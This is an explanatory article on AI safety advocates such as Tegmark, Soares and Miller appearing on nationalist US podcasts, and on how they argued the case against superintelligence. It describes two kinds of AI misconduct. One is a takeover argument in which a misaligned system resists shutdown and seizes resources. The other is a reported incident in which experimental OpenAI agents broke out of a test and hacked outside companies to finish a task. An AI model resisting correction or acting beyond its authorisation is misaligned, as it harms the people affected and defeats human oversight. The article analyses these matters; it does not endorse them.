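# AI safety researchers and advocates as guests on nationalist podcasts and broadcasts

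## The shows, the guests and the warning they brought

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some people in the field believe that AI much more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. For years they made that case mainly to universities, foundations, AI companies and government officials. In 2025 several of them also took it to the populist right, the nationalist wing of US conservatism, which is hostile to elites, open borders and large technology companies. They appeared on *War Room*, the daily political programme of the former White House strategist Steve Bannon, on the broadcaster Glenn Beck's programme, and on a few smaller shows. The three most important guests are Max Tegmark, a physicist, Nate Soares, the president of a research institute, and Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist.

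### The warning in outline

Superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. It is a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any mental task about as well as a capable human. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but the companies are open about wanting one. The Blaze's *‘Permanent dystopia’* (2025) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made that point to Beck in April 2025. His definition of superintelligence added that the systems would be fully autonomous, with no person directing each step.

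Speakers on air often don't distinguish between the two terms. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, asked Beck's audience to imagine a new country with ten million digital inhabitants who never sleep or eat and are each as capable as a Nobel laureate (The Blaze published the passage). Individually, the inhabitants are no more capable than the best humans, but their number and tirelessness would let the country outmatch any other.

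Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Some people expect it because of how companies make these systems. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when it misbehaves they can look for the faulty line. The developers of a modern AI model start instead with a huge network of numbers and run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts them to produce outputs that score better. The finished model may work very well, but nobody wrote down its behaviour, and nobody can reliably work out its aims from the numbers. Soares calls this "grown not crafted", according to Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025). A model can therefore score well in training for reasons its makers did not have in mind, and this may become apparent only in situations the training did not cover.

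The extinction argument builds on this. Suppose a company makes a superintelligence whose goals differ from what people want. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and energy, and harder to reach if someone switches the system off. The system therefore has a reason to gather resources and resist correction, even if it doesn't hate humans. It succeeds because it is better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering. Humans die because they are in its way, or because it uses the resources they need to survive for something else.

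Listeners can reject the argument at several points. They may think superintelligence is a century away and so little reason to worry now, or they may expect engineers to find and fix bad goals along the way. Experience supports the second objection, since people made aircraft and medicines safe largely by learning from failures. Soares replies that superintelligence allows no second try, because a system that has already won will not let its makers repair it. He also expects threshold effects, where a modest gain in capability can greatly increase what a mind can do, so good behaviour in weaker systems proves little about stronger ones. He compares the task with computer security, where a single remaining hole defeats a defence if an opponent is clever enough to find it.

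He proposes an international ban on research towards superintelligence. He gave much the same account to Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington foreign-policy institute, and they discussed whether the United States, China and other countries could agree on a freeze. Listeners will also hear the term "p(doom)", a speaker's own judgement of the chance that AI kills all humans. Two speakers who accept every step above can still give very different numbers.

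### Which shows count

Here, a nationalist or populist-right show is one whose host or publisher regularly argues for the nationalist wing of the American right and speaks to the audience as people who share that cause. Who actually listens to the show does not affect the classification.

*War Room* easily qualifies as a nationalist show. Its host, Steve Bannon, was White House chief strategist in Donald Trump's first term, and the cable channel Real America's Voice carries it. Inskeep (2025), in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, an interview for the public broadcaster NPR, says the programme fills 22 hours a week and mixes populist economics with the claim that Trump's opponents stole an election.

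A stricter rule could leave out Beck, a co-founder of Blaze Media who comes from conservative talk radio and whose main theme is the Constitution. He belongs here because his network openly sides with Trump's movement. The Blaze's write-up of his Tegmark interview credits Trump with putting the United States back on top as a global superpower, and the site closes with an appeal to readers who love America and defend the Constitution.

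*American Thought Leaders* counts as nationalist because of its publisher, The Epoch Times. Practitioners of the Falun Gong spiritual movement founded the paper, which fiercely opposes the Chinese Communist Party and is friendly to Trump. The show's host, Jan Jekielek, conducts long and fairly quiet interviews, and a disclaimer separates his views from the paper's. The American Conservative, a magazine, has the longest nationalist history of the four. Pat Buchanan co-founded it in 2002, when he was already arguing against foreign wars, free trade and high immigration. Its staff make a video show, *TAC Right Now*.

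General-interest podcasts don't count under the rule, even when much of their audience leans right. Joe Rogan's is the obvious example. Another is the British podcaster Konstantin Kisin's interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy about AI's potential to replace or kill humanity (The Singju Post has a transcript). Hosts like these have opinions, sometimes strong ones, but they do not run a movement's programme. A host who does can fit a guest's warning to his existing cause by changing the culprit or the remedy, and his followers can take the guest's presence as support for that cause. Those effects would be hard to see among the many ordinary interviews if every podcast with conservative listeners counted.

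Three appearances fall close to the line:

- Hugh Hewitt, a conservative radio host of the older Republican kind, interviewed Harris in August 2023. Hewitt (2023), in *Technologist Tristan Harris On “The Social Dilemma,” “The A.I. Dilemma” and “The Trust Dilemma”*, called him extremely persuasive and his view very dystopian. Hewitt is on the right without being a populist, so the interview stays out.
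- Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his co-author, debated Oren Cass on the podcast of American Compass, Cass's think tank, in American Compass' *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?* The economics there is close to Bannon's. The podcast, though, is a policy discussion with a sceptical host, and it does little to rally anyone.
- Harris filled the second hour of Megyn Kelly's show on 29 April 2026, episode 1306, in The Megyn Kelly Show's *James Comey and Violent Threats Against Trump, with Victor Davis Hanson* (2026). Kelly is sympathetic to Trump, but in the same episode she called his Justice Department's case against James Comey weak on its face. She also said that she had agreed to have Harris on only if he brought solutions, because she did not want simply to depress her audience.

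Kelly's is the hardest of the three to exclude, and readers who count her as part of the populist right can add that episode to the table below.

### Who appeared, and when

Tegmark is a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the author of *Life 3.0* and the founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In October 2025 the institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bannon and Beck signed the statement. Shapira also hosted a debate in which Tegmark defended a ban and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, opposed it.

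Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation in California that has studied the control of superintelligent AI for longer than almost anyone. He and the institute's founder, Yudkowsky, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

Miller is an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico who worked on neural networks and autonomous robots as a young researcher. He describes himself as a conservative, unlike most people in AI safety. He reached nationalist audiences through the National Conservatism conference (NatCon), a yearly meeting of nationalist politicians, writers and broadcasters, where he gave a talk against superintelligence in September 2025.

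On *War Room*, these guests often dealt with Joe Allen rather than Bannon. Allen covered technology as the show's transhumanism editor. Transhumanism is the project of using technology to take people beyond their present bodies and minds. He has since left the show. Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* describes him as its former transhumanism editor, and Spitfire News found him at a meeting of Humans First, an activist group where he is now an organiser.

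The table lists the confirmed appearances that meet the rule. A dash marks a missing length.

| Date | Guest | Show and host | Length | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 24 April 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | *The Glenn Beck Program*, Glenn Beck | — | His group had published its scenario *AI 2027* that month |
| Mid-2025 | Tristan Harris | Glenn Beck's radio programme | — | Debate in Congress over the "Big Beautiful Bill" |
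| 3 June 2025 | Max Tegmark | *American Thought Leaders*, Jan Jekielek | 1 hour | General interview on superintelligence |
| Early September 2025 | Geoffrey Miller | *War Room*, Joe Allen | Short | NatCon, Washington |
| By mid-September 2025 | Nate Soares | *War Room*, Joe Allen | — | Weeks around the release of his book |
| 19 September 2025 | Geoffrey Miller | *War Room*, Steve Bannon's show | 48 minutes | Follow-up to NatCon |
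| September 2025 or later | Nate Soares | *TAC Right Now*, Harrison Berger and Joseph Addington | — | His book |
| Late 2025 (inferred) | Max Tegmark | *The Glenn Beck Program*, Glenn Beck | — | Petition of the Future of Life Institute |
| Episodes 4870 and 4898 | Max Tegmark | *War Room*, Steve Bannon's show | — | — |

Some of these dates are more certain than others. Jekielek's interview first went out on Epoch TV on 3 June, according to The Epoch Times' *Max Tegmark* (2025), and the hour-long podcast, The Epoch Times' *Max Tegmark on AI Superintelligence* (2025), followed a day later, so both dates circulate. The date of Tegmark's visit to Beck is inferred from the write-up, which is undated but mentions a petition by Tegmark's institute that Beck had already signed. The October statement fits that description. The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now* mentions Soares's "new book" when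 introducing him, which suggests the autumn of 2025. Harris's interview dates from the weeks when Congress was arguing over whether Trump's budget bill should stop states from regulating AI.

Steve Bannon's *War Room* covered AI well before it is known to have hosted a researcher. In *Joe Allen: Elon Musk Enters the AI Arms Race*, a clip that a reposting site dates to 18 April 2023, Allen discussed the competition between AI companies without a researcher. Soares, the first researcher confirmed as a guest on the show, appeared more than two years later. Elsewhere on the populist right, the earliest dated appearance is Kokotajlo's, in April 2025. Harris may have appeared even earlier, since he and Beck greeted each other that summer as if they had done this before. An earlier guest on *War Room* may also have been missed because the show has so much airtime. Miller's 48-minute interview, the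 longest on the show with a known length, took up less than 4 per cent of a week's broadcasts.

Other people are mentioned as guests without a confirmed appearance. Connor Leahy, who directs the US work of the campaign group ControlAI, has been on Fox News, CNN and the BBC, according to ControlAI's *Connor Leahy*, but a general Fox News credit does not establish that a populist host interviewed him. Yampolskiy's interview with Kisin falls outside the rule. Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative activist against unregulated AI, signed a letter to Trump together with Bannon in May 2026, but this does not establish that he appeared on Bannon's show.

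Quotations from these broadcasts need checking against the recordings, because speech-recognition software or hurried typists produced much of the written record. The rush transcript of Glenn Beck's *Is AI now UNCONTROLLABLE?* carries a warning that it may contain errors, and in the opening exchange it has Harris telling Beck, "Always good to be we." The transcript of Kelly's episode is worse. It gives the terrace level of a Washington hotel as the "terrorist level", and it has no speaker labels, so her questions and her guests' answers run together.

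The missing speaker labels are more misleading than the misspellings. Early in that block, Kelly previews the second hour with a remark about AI curing most diseases by 2030 and then wiping people out with a nuclear bomb that a machine sets off. The remark reads like a guest's forecast, though Harris had not yet spoken. A critic who attributed it to Harris would be attacking an AI safety advocate for something a talk-show host said.

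### Why the guests went

From January 2025 Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, so anyone who wanted a federal law on AI, or a treaty with China, needed Republican votes. Miller made this argument to other advocates after NatCon. He thought most of them leaned left and were overlooking possible allies on the side that held power. About 1,200 people had registered for the conference, many of them administration staff, and the speakers included Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, Russell Vought, the budget director, and Senator Josh Hawley. Miller's interviews with Allen grew out of his visit to the conference.

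The governing party was also divided, which gave outsiders a chance to find allies. Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, a White House correspondent, told Bannon on *War Room* in January 2026 that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention, as Perrotta (2026) reports in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*. One, which she linked to the investor Marc Andreessen, consisted of accelerationists, people who want AI developed as fast as possible with few legal limits. The other three were united against it, and they included a populist coalition worried about jobs and manufacturing. This is one reporter's account. Even though it places three of the four coalitions against the accelerationists, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that the prevailing view inside the White House still favored light regulation and striking down most state AI laws in May 2026, when more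 than 60 Trump allies asked him to have AI systems vetted before release.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade, wealthy donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. The money put people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government, but it did much less to change public opinion. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked extinction last among their worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. Then anger at AI companies grew in both parties, and advocates saw an opening. Ben Cumming, who runs communications at Tegmark's institute, told the paper that no other issue had Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders fighting for the same thing. Promoting the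 cause is part of his job, but all four have criticised the industry.

Soares also had a simpler reason, which was that he had a book to sell. In the same season he spoke to the Carnegie Endowment, American Compass and his own movement's podcasts, so the nationalist shows were a few stops on a long book tour, and he had not given up on elite institutions. Tegmark's and Miller's appearances look more like a deliberate effort to reach the right.

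Bannon was already worried about AI when the guests arrived, and the Seismic ranking also helps to explain why. According to Axios, by the spring of 2026 he had been warning his audience for more than a year about what AI could do to jobs. The public already ranked that fear well above the one his guests had come to talk about.

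## The case Tegmark and Soares made on air

Since people rank extinction last among their worries about AI, a guest on a populist show had good reason to talk mostly about jobs. Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that would be a mistake. A review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, describes the disagreement. Some advocates favour moderate, cautious language because it keeps academics, companies and governments willing to talk to them. The institute believes that the public is sick of carefully tested messages and might turn against AI if someone stated the case plainly.

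If the institute is right, advocates can make largely the same argument to any audience, because everyone dies in the bad outcome and none of the premises depends on a view about taxes, immigration or Trump. Tegmark similarly told the left-wing news programme Democracy Now! in July 2026 that a coalition from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon now thought the lack of rules for AI companies was "nuts", according to the programme's transcript, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*.

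Alexander writes, a little dryly, that both camps honestly hold their positions and don't want to adjust them for publicity, and that each also happens to think its own message is better publicity. The institute would deliver the blunt version regardless, so it is not a neutral judge of how well that version works.

### Tegmark on *War Room*

Tegmark promoted the Statement on Superintelligence on episode 4870, which aired on 22 October 2025, the week his institute released it. The signatories were varied enough to support a claim of broad agreement. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* lists Bannon beside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Tegmark also appeared on episode 4898. He argued on the show that the timeline for superintelligence is two to ten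 years, that the companies are automating their own research, that superintelligence is still not inevitable, and that the public does not want it.

Tegmark's timeline is a reply to listeners who think the danger is a century away. He does not need the low end of his range to be right, because most people plan more than ten years ahead. He told Democracy Now! that the short estimates come from leaders of the AI companies, most of whom expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within about two years, while some say five. Those leaders raise money on the prospect, which is a reason to discount their forecasts. He also cited a paper he had co-written that put GPT-4 at 27 per cent of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57 per cent. Two scores are not enough to predict when AGI will arrive, because the missing abilities may be harder to build than the existing ones. But GPT-5 was almost a year old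 when he cited its score, so the score probably understated the companies' progress.

Automated research is how AGI would lead to something worse. At present people do much of the work of producing the next model. Tegmark described a later stage, usually called recursive self-improvement, at which somebody presses a button and ChatGPT-7 builds ChatGPT-8, which then builds ChatGPT-9, until the systems are as far above people as people are above mice or snails. He likened this to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. He made the comparison on Democracy Now!, but it would have suited Bannon's audience well, because the phrase reminds many on the American right of the theory that Covid escaped from a Chinese laboratory.

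The loop might run more slowly than Tegmark suggests. A new model needs chips, electricity and long training runs as well as clever researchers. He himself describes the hardware as a data centre the size of an aircraft hangar that draws a gigawatt of power, which would take a long time to build and be hard to hide.

Tegmark says superintelligence is not inevitable, but in May 2022 he told *Discover* magazine that AGI was "pretty inevitable", according to the collection of his public claims at Improve the News, a site run by a foundation he heads. These statements don't contradict each other, because AGI and superintelligence are different things. But if AGI soon builds superintelligence by automating research, anyone who expects the first and hopes to prevent the second needs a way to keep one from leading to the other. To do this, Tegmark wants a red line that forbids recursive self-improvement.

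The transcript of episode 4870 attributes some remarks about a two-year-old son and about merging with machines to Joe Allen, but they may be Tegmark's. The topic does not identify the speaker, since Allen covered transhumanism for the show and Tegmark discussed the same subject with Beck. Anyone quoting either man on it should first check the voice on the video.

### Four answers for Glenn Beck

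Beck asked Tegmark how to stop people like Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Blaze Media (2025) presented his answer as four steps, which are more closely connected than a list suggests.

The first is to stop believing that superintelligence is inevitable. Tegmark called that belief the lobbyists' "number one psy-op trick", and offered human cloning as the counterexample. Cloning a person is technically feasible, but people around the world feared losing control over their own species, and cloning became so stigmatised that it didn't happen. That one case refutes the claim that whatever can be built will be built, but it is weaker evidence that a ban on superintelligence would hold. Human cloning offers companies almost nothing to sell and armies no advantage, whereas AI companies expect AI to be worth enormous sums well before it becomes dangerous. Tegmark did not give Beck an example of a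 technology that people gave up despite large profits and a military use, which would be a closer precedent.

A listener who accepts the cloning story will still ask what happens if only Americans stop. Tegmark answered that Beijing values control even more than technological dominance. He argued that superintelligence would take power away from both governments, so neither has any reason to build it, and he called the contest a "suicide race". This argument works only if both governments believe they could not control the system. A government that badly wants control and expects the system to obey has every reason to build it first. Tegmark's answer on China therefore depends on the technical argument about misalignment, and a listener who has not heard that argument has little way of judging his answer.

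Tegmark's third answer was regulation, and his example was thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed for morning sickness in the 1950s and 1960s and that caused severe birth defects. He told Beck that companies could once sell any medicine they liked, until such tragedies led governments to impose rules. He added that exempting AI companies from safety standards would be "corporate welfare", a phrase likely to appeal to an audience that dislikes both subsidies and large technology firms.

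The history differs from the version Beck's listeners heard. Blaze Media's figure of more than 100,000 severe birth defects is about ten times the usual estimate. Since 1938, American law had required drug makers to show that new medicines were safe, and thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, would not approve it. Congress tightened the rules in 1962. The true story arguably supports Tegmark's argument better than the version he told, because an official with the power to refuse approval prevented most of the harm in the United States while it was happening elsewhere.

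His fourth answer was that people should speak up. Many stay silent, he said, because they feel powerless or fear being called Luddites, though by his figure fewer than 5 per cent of Americans want the race. This completes the cloning argument, because stigma stopped cloning and a stigma can form only if people can see that others disapprove. A public petition can show them this, and Beck urged his audience to sign the one created by Tegmark's institute. Blaze Media describes the petition as a way of holding AI developers accountable. If it was the October statement, as seems likely, it went considerably further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

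### The "alien species"

The Epoch Times gave Tegmark an hour on *American Thought Leaders* and put the phrase "alien species" in the episode's title. The idea is that a superintelligence would be a competitor with its own aims, and that calling it a tool misleads people about what they would be living with. His main reason for worry, quoted in the episode description, is that researchers are much closer to working out how to build such systems than how to control them.

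A year later he used the same image with a very different audience, telling Democracy Now! that people should think of today's most advanced AI as an alien type of being. As an analogy, he suggested going to the local zoo and asking which species is in the cages and which is in charge.

The zoo comparison is vivid and quick to describe, but it leaves out the important fact that people will design the AI, while zoo animals did not design their keepers. Someone who expects engineers to build an obedient system will therefore think the comparison misses the point. To answer that person, Tegmark needs the quoted claim about control and a reason to believe it, and the comparison provides neither.

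By July 2026 Tegmark also had a real incident to cite. OpenAI had disclosed that experimental agents, AI systems that act on a computer instead of just answering questions, had broken out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and several others. In Tegmark's account, an agent spent four and a half days on a task before deciding that its best route was to hack its way onto the open internet. He called the incident a canary in the coal mine and said that such systems have goals of their own. The canary description seems fair for medium-term worries about control, but the claim about goals goes further than his own account, in which OpenAI had set the task and the agent chose a route that nobody had authorised. The incident is good evidence for one part of the extinction argument, that a capable system will seize resources when they help it finish a job, but much weaker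 evidence on whether training gives systems alien aims.

Tegmark also tends to describe a different outcome from Soares, whose book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. With Beck and on *Democracy Now!* he spoke of people losing control or of machines replacing them, and he rarely said outright that everyone would die. Loss of control is easier to defend because a listener can accept it without believing that a machine would kill anybody.

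### Soares's argument and the time it takes

Soares argues that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody can check the goals that result. A superhuman system with the wrong goals would win against humanity, he says, and there would be no second try. Each step of the argument depends on the one before, and together they lead him to call for an international ban.

Most listeners will find the first step in Soares's argument the least familiar. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he explained it by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and humans evolved appetites for things like sugar and sex as a result. For a very long time, following those appetites did produce descendants. Then people invented artificial sweeteners and contraceptives, which satisfy the appetites without serving their original purpose. This would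 have been hard to predict from watching only early humans. Soares expects AI training to work similarly, producing systems that behave helpfully in tests because of drives that will lead to different behaviour once the systems have more options.

The comparison is suggestive, but developers, unlike natural selection, can examine a model's behaviour, retrain it and test it again. Soares answers this objection with the rest of his argument, which is why he spends so long on it. Besides computer security, the book draws comparisons with space probes, which engineers cannot repair after launch, and nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than their operators can react. Soares and Yudkowsky think superintelligence combines all of these difficulties.

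All this takes time to explain. According to the chapter list for Soares's interview with the Future of Life Institute, he starts on growing versus crafting after about 12 minutes and later spends about 51 minutes on the illusion of control, the failure of trial and error, the lack of retries, computer security and the various "curses". The international ban comes up after an hour and 32 minutes. Tegmark's public radio conversation about the October statement, in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), lasted just under eight minutes.

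The short versions of the argument keep its beginning and end but mostly omit the steps between them. The American Conservative's *Nate Soares Warns of Superintelligent AI* gives Soares's argument in one sentence, saying that the leading companies are on track to build machines smarter than any human at all mental tasks and that success would probably end humanity. It doesn't explain how such a machine would come to have bad goals. Blaze Media's account of Tegmark's visit to Beck goes from superintelligence to enslavement by a digital master without describing a mechanism. Even in the full Democracy Now! transcript, Tegmark says that the systems have goals and that smarter species dominate, but he never explains why the goals would be wrong.

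Testimony from insiders often takes the place of technical argument. Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025), a public-radio report on Soares's warning that time is running out, notes that the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, signed a 2023 statement acknowledging a risk of extinction. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that he had read almost all the comments from more than a thousand scientists and AI company employees who had signed a letter on slowing down, and that many of them thought we were two years from losing control. This approach is sensible on air, because a listener cannot assess an argument about training in eight minutes but can reasonably take notice when people inside the companies are frightened. However, it tells the listener who is worried without explaining why, so a confident engineer on the next show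 could change the listener's mind.

"No second try" is the most serious loss, because Tegmark's favourite example suggests the opposite. After the thalidomide disaster, people learned from it and made better rules. Soares says that superintelligence will not allow this. Tegmark does propose making the rules before a disaster, but a listener who remembers only the thalidomide story could fairly conclude that society usually fixes these things after the first tragedy.

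### The same case for opponents of Trump

Soares also appeared on shows whose hosts oppose Bannon's politics. He was a guest on the podcast of Yascha Mounk, a political scientist and critic of populism, and, in November 2025, on that of Rick Wilson, a former Republican strategist who helped found the Lincoln Project, which campaigns against Trump.

The American Conservative's summary and the notes for Wilson's episode describe the same danger. The notes, the Lincoln Project's *AI* (2025), say the episode will cover how humanity might "code itself into extinction". Their mention of machines that learn faster than their makers and of "emergent behavior" (abilities or habits that developers did not plan) faintly echoes the argument about growing AI. The American Conservative's summary blames "the leading AI companies" in neutral terms. Wilson's notes are much angrier and describe billionaires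 racing to build digital gods, Silicon Valley messiahs, greed, hubris, and governments that regulate AI like a new brand of toaster.

An anti-Trump audience does not seem to explain the anger, because Beck, who is on the other side of the argument about Trump, blamed the same people and made the same religious joke about them. He told Tegmark that Altman believes he is creating God. Soares's argument doesn't require a villain, since careful and well-meaning engineers would also fail if he is right, but the hosts supply one. Neither the summary nor the notes mention an international ban as a remedy. Both are advertisements for the episodes, so the omission shows what the publishers thought would attract an audience and does not show that Soares left it out.

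Tegmark's appearances allow a fuller comparison:

| | To Beck, late 2025 | To a left-wing audience, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Precedents | Human cloning, thalidomide | Thalidomide, restaurant inspections, US–Soviet arms deals |
| What people stand to lose | Control, and their humanity if they merge with machines | Control, and also jobs and children's safety |
| Culprits | Altman and company lobbyists | Altman, company lobbyists and the owners who would pocket workers' wages |
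| China | Wants control too, so won't build it | The same, and it already regulates AI more strictly |
| Remedy | Safety standards and a petition | Safety standards, no self-improving AI, agreements with China |

Tegmark's core argument is the same one he made before his visits to the populist right. Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024) reports that, almost a year before he appeared on *War Room*, he presented a technology conference in Lisbon with a choice between using AI to solve real problems and building something people can't control.

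Discussions of Altman's writing differed in emphasis from show to show. Blaze Media quotes his 2017 essay "The Merge", which describes the fusion of people and machines and says that humans will "design our own descendants". With Beck, the essay came up in a discussion of cyborgs and transhumanism. On Democracy Now!, Tegmark cited what is apparently the same essay as a plan for a robotic species that would succeed humans, and did not mention the fusion. He added that companies give robots two arms and two legs so that the robots can replace all human workers and the wages can go to the machines' owners.

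Some of these differences have causes other than tailoring. Tegmark talked about robots and his line that AI is less regulated than sandwiches because the presenters asked him about both. In his example, a health inspector who finds 18 rats in his sandwich shop's kitchen can close the shop, but can do nothing if Tegmark announces that he will release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds instead. The OpenAI hack was also new. Blaze Media's staff reduced a whole interview to four points, so Tegmark may well have told Beck things that they left out.

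He told the left-wing audience more about China. He said that Beijing had cracked down on AI companions only weeks before and requires labels on AI-generated content. Those rules are evidence that China will restrain its companies, though not that it would stop them from building more capable systems. He also pointed out that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev made nuclear agreements despite having very little trust in each other. A few months earlier, he had sat on a panel about AI risk that Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, lists two Chinese scholars among the other speakers, so he did not have to make the case about China's interests alone.

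Tegmark asks for two remedies that are easy to confuse. One is the October statement's prohibition on developing superintelligence. The other is a set of safety standards like those for food and medicine, under which a company must show that a product is safe before releasing it. He had to defend the ban in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that also covered liability law and the risks of one country stopping alone, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. With Beck and on *Democracy Now!*, he mostly asked for the far more ordinary-sounding safety standards.

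In practice the standards might amount to a ban, since nobody today could show that a superintelligence was safe. But a rule about releasing products does not cover what a company does in its own laboratory, and OpenAI had not released the agents that attacked Hugging Face. To cover such a case, the rules would have to apply to testing and development, as drug law does when it requires permission for trials on people. Tegmark's red line on self-improvement and the prohibition in the statement that Bannon and Beck signed would both apply at those stages.

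## Miller's case built on conservative values

Geoffrey Miller thinks advocates should start from what an audience already values and show how superintelligence threatens it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead puts the extinction argument bluntly to everyone. Miller tried his approach at NatCon in September 2025, in a 15-minute talk called "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything". About a week later he posted the text on the forum LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). The post is the fullest written record of an AI safety advocate arguing to nationalists in their own terms.

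Miller spoke in a session on "AI and the American Soul", alongside Wynton Hall, Spencer Klavan and Jeffrey Tucker. In other sessions, Senator Hawley talked about unemployment, Mike Benz about censorship and Rachel Bovard about transhumanism, so suspicion of AI companies was already present at the event. Miller thought most attendees were Christian, and priests, ministers and rabbis gave blessings. He introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent, and joked that universities still had four or five people like him.

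### Extinction first, and briefly

Miller said superintelligence would ruin five things that national conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He began with survival, which took up well under a fifth of the talk.

Miller began, as Soares does, by saying that nobody writes or understands the inner workings of a modern AI system. Developers train the best ones on more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the result is over a trillion numbers. He said a person would need about 130,000 years to read them aloud, or roughly four seconds a number without a break. He then cited Hinton, Bengio and the heads of four AI companies, all of whom have warned of extinction. Like Tegmark's, his short version of the argument does not explain why a system that nobody understands would want to kill anyone.

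Miller told the audience that most AI safety experts put the chance of doom at 20 per cent or more, and that his own estimate was well over 50. He compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette in which people disagree only about whether the revolver holds one round or five. According to Shapira's *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, he had put the chance at 50 per cent that July on the podcast Doom Debates. His estimate may have risen over the summer, or he may have rounded it differently for a new audience.

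Miller also claimed that the more people know about AI, the higher their p(doom). A reader of the text objected that thousands of engineers know a great deal about AI and still build it. Miller then narrowed the claim to people who know about AI risk and AI safety. The narrower claim is probably true, but it proves little, because people who already fear AI are more likely to spend years studying its dangers.

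After this he set extinction aside, because he had found that many listeners were "weirdly unconcerned" by it and thought it too speculative or too far off. He would talk instead about the AI industry's best case, in which everybody lives. This order is sensible because a listener who thinks extinction is science fiction can still believe in any of the other four harms.

### What people would lose even if they lived

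Miller said his own students could use AI to cheat on every online quiz and term paper, so he had gone back to paper tests in the classroom. The industry's answer is the personal AI tutor, an idea he traced to Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*. He granted that such tutors could teach very well, but he worried about whose values they would teach. He left the audience to choose between Christian family values and those of the San Francisco Bay Area.

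Miller spent the most time on work, where he compared AI systems to immigrants. He said national conservatives oppose the arrival of millions of people who want American jobs or welfare and do not share American traditions, yet the Trump administration was ignoring an invasion across the country's "digital borders". He argued that AI systems would take jobs but would not assimilate, marry or go to church. He added that anyone worried about immigrants having more children than natives should consider how fast a superintelligence could copy itself.

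The part about copying is sound, because a company can duplicate a trained model as quickly as it finds chips to run it on. The comparison fails on border control. American companies build these systems in American data centres, so the remedy would have to be a law about what companies may make. The economics also differ, in a way that helps Miller's case. Immigrants create work for other people by spending their wages on food and rent, which AI systems don't do. This spending is one reason economists usually find that immigration does little to natives' employment. Miller could have made the case about jobs without mentioning immigrants, and a listener who thinks he is wrong about them may well reject the rest of his argument along with the comparison.

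Miller expected economists to reply that new technology always creates new jobs. He agreed that it would, but said superintelligences would learn those jobs faster than people could retrain. Comparative advantage is a better reply. As long as chips are scarce, their owners will use them where they earn most, which leaves other work for people even if machines could do it better. That work might not pay enough to live on, so Miller's conclusion could survive in a weaker form, in which people have jobs but can't support a family on them.

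Miller next argued that AI would make Americans dependent on the government. AI companies would earn all the income and pay most of it in tax, which the government would hand out as welfare. He put the cost at $20 trillion a year, nearly $60,000 for every American and about two thirds of what the country now produces. A much richer economy could afford that, but Miller asked how long the companies would go on paying. This is the strongest question in the talk, because people who produce nothing the companies need would have little power to make them pay. He then described the result in terms his audience would feel: husbands who are no longer breadwinners, mothers on welfare and children who are wards of the state.

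Miller had linked work and family for other audiences as well. In *Professor Geoffrey Miller, Part II*, Keller's interview with him for a newsletter sceptical of technology, he predicted that mass unemployment would make people lose their self-esteem, sense of meaning and attraction to one another, and that the upheavals of the late 1960s would look trivial by comparison.

Miller began the section on marriage by disclosing that he is chief science adviser to Keeper, a matchmaking company that uses AI to pair people who want marriage and children. He has no objection to narrow AI of that sort, but he objects to artificial girlfriends and boyfriends, which can be endlessly charming, know all the user's favourite books and do not expect fidelity. He thought young people who got used to that would find no real person worth marrying.

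On religion, Miller quoted Pope Leo XIV's warning about AI and human dignity, then criticized AI developers. He said most of them are Bay Area atheists who look down on traditional faith and have replaced it with a coming superintelligence. He used their joke name for it, the "sand-god", which refers to the sand used to make the silicon chips that superintelligence would be built from. He said it would be all-knowing, all-powerful and everywhere, but would offer no love, mercy or salvation and might not tolerate other gods.

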